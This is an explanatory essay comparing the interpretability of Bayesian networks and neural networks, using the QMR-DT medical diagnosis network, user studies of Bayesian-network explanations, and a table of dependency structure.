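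A commenter on the post also pointed out that people usually design each part of a probabilistic model to do a job they can describe, whereas ordinary training adjusts a whole neural network at once to improve its output. Wentworth agreed that this makes a probabilistic model more interpretable than a neural network of the same complexity, but said the central problem is still matching internal variables to the world. The commenter accepted that the difference is mostly one of degree when the probabilistic model is learned from data.

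Wentworth also wanted to compare systems with equal abilities. People can't write a Bayesian network by hand that does everything a large neural network does, so a computer would have to learn much of its structure. Another commenter added that nobody would have time to name a billion nodes.

One commenter gave a different reply, arguing that running a standard inference algorithm on an explicit network limits what a system can do and leaves less room for dangerous calculations. People can check the algorithm once and reuse it. But the limit is weaker than it looks, because we can use Buntine's deterministic nodes to write any feed-forward network as a Bayesian network, and inference in that network reproduces the forward pass. To rule out a calculation, we would also have to restrict the network's size or the kinds of node it can contain.

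Wentworth restated this reply as a thought experiment. If researchers found that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference on some large Bayesian network, that would be a huge advance even if the nodes had no names, and anyone who uses a Bayesian network directly has this knowledge from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this argument. It is a good one, because the researchers would know which activations were beliefs, how new evidence should change them and what errors to expect. Garnier-Brun and colleagues came close to such a discovery when belief propagation predicted how well their transformers would do on unfamiliar trees. Schlesinger's correspondence is not a discovery of this kind, because it assigns a Bayesian network to a neural network before anyone has examined what the neural network does.

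### A diagnosis network with named nodes

QMR-DT is a Bayesian network for diagnosis in internal medicine, and every node in it has a medical name. It is based on an expert system called Quick Medical Reference. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (2013) describes a version with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings (such as symptoms and test results) and 40,740 arrows from diseases to the findings they can cause.

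The numbers on the arrows have plain meanings too. Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, define qⱼ as the probability that disease j, if present, would cause a given finding by itself. A finding is absent only if every possible cause fails to produce it:

P(finding absent | diseases) = (1 − q₀) × ∏ⱼ (1 − qⱼ)

The product covers the diseases the patient has, and q₀ accounts for causes outside the network. If q₀ is 0.01 and the patient has two diseases with values of 0.6 and 0.3, the finding is present with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.72.

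We can also write this probability as 1 − e⁻ᵗ, where t is a bias plus a weighted sum over the diseases. This is the formula for a neural network unit with an unusual activation function. So Wentworth is right that the calculation doesn't use the names.

Names do matter for setting and checking the numbers. For each disease and finding, the Quick Medical Reference knowledge base records a score from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease have the finding. A doctor can estimate this frequency, and others can check the estimate against medical records. With an unnamed variable, nobody knows which patients to look at. A node named after a disease may not track that disease, but we know how to check whether it does.

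Collecting this knowledge took about 25 person-years for a version with 576 diseases and over 4,000 findings, according to *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (2013). At the same rate per node, a network with a billion nodes would take more than five million person-years. Language models may speed this up. *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network* describes a trial in which four clinicians each had 50 minutes to build a network for staging cancer of the larynx, with a language model suggesting refinements.

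A correctly named node can also have the wrong probability. QMR-DT assumes that diseases are independent of each other before any findings are known. Suppose that diseases A and B each affect 1% of patients, but 30% of patients with A also have B. If we set A to present and have no findings relevant to B, the network still gives B a probability of 1%.

Names also don't show how the network reaches a diagnosis. Jaakkola and Jordan's difficult test cases had a median of 36 positive findings, and each finding can have many causes. They estimated that exact inference would take an average of 50 years on the computers of the time, so they developed a variational approximation.

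### How well people understand named networks

People can struggle to understand much smaller networks. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues cite explaining away as one reason the results can be counter-intuitive and hard to interpret.

Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, tested explanations of a small teaching network about lung disease. They analysed answers from 21 people with a background in computer science or engineering, few of whom knew much about Bayesian networks. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation helped them understand how and why a probability had changed. An explanation that stated the change and showed the named network before and after the evidence scored 3.24, slightly above neutral. One that followed the evidence from node to node scored 4.1.

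The better explanation was also a simplification. Across seven networks, its implied probabilities differed from those of belief propagation by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, though the two were strongly correlated. An explanation can therefore help people feel they understand a network while misstating the strength of the evidence.

Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, surveyed 20 people about a Bayesian network for a homicide case and four methods of explaining it. Eleven said the network itself gave the most insight. This supports Bayesian networks' reputation for being easy to understand, but the survey measured only whether people thought they understood.

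In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) gave 59 members of the public three hard reasoning problems. Those who learned to build Bayesian networks with a software tool earned 48% of the marks on the explicit questions, while those with only general training in probability earned 20%. The tool group had more training time, and the software did the calculations, so higher marks don't necessarily mean that people understood the reasoning. Still, writing a problem as a Bayesian network with named variables helped them solve it.

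Researchers are still looking for better ways to explain Bayesian networks. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025) tested a tool that describes a network's reasoning in words while colouring and animating the relevant parts of the diagram. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) compiles a network into another form to explain its decisions, and illustrates this with a diagnosis network of only six named variables.

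### What "precise semantics" allows

Li and colleagues say that their infinite tree gives a neural network "precise semantics", meaning a joint distribution over all its variables. With this distribution we can fix an output and ask about the hidden variables, or sample the hidden variables to study how they relate. They also hope to connect neural networks to other probability models. In genetics, for example, they would like to reason backwards from a desired change in gene activity to the DNA variants that might produce it. They have not yet tested this, and such reasoning would require adding a probability distribution over the inputs.

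The answers depend strongly on which Bayesian model is used. In the earlier example with a weight of 8, observing a positive output raised the hidden variable's probability from 0.5 to 0.89 in the corresponding Bayesian network, which the forward pass only approximates. In the infinite tree, which the forward pass matches exactly, the probability stayed at 0.5, so the observation gave no information about the variable.

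Both answers are precise, but neither explains what the variable represents. Li and colleagues also call the infinite tree easy to understand, because it has a simple shape and follows the original network. That holds for its construction and for how inference works in it, but not for what its variables mean, since the construction only copies variables that already had no names.

### What a map of dependencies adds

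In a Bayesian network, a missing arrow between two variables means that neither directly affects the other. QMR-DT could have about 2.2 million arrows from diseases to findings but has only 1.9% of them. On average, a finding has ten possible causes, few enough for a doctor to consider one at a time.

A fully connected neural network with layers of the same sizes would have all 2.2 million connections, and so would its corresponding Bayesian network. The graph implies some independence between hidden variables, but this follows from the architecture and is equally true before training. Getting a more specific map requires examining the trained weights and activations, which can be done without treating the units as random variables.

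| Model | Joint distribution | Map of dependencies | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMR-DT | All diseases and findings | 1.9% of possible arrows | Every node |
| Large Bayesian network learned from data | All variables | Depends on how many arrows the learning method leaves out | Measured variables only |
| Fully connected neural network | None over the hidden units | All possible arrows between neighbouring layers | Inputs and outputs only |
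| Its corresponding Bayesian network | All other variables, given the inputs | The same arrows | Inputs and outputs only |

Sparse connections can also help people work out what an unnamed node represents. If we erased the name of one disease in QMR-DT but kept the names of the findings, a doctor could often recognise the disease from the findings connected to it, which number 76 on average. A hidden unit with positive and negative weights to all 4,040 findings would be much harder to recognise.
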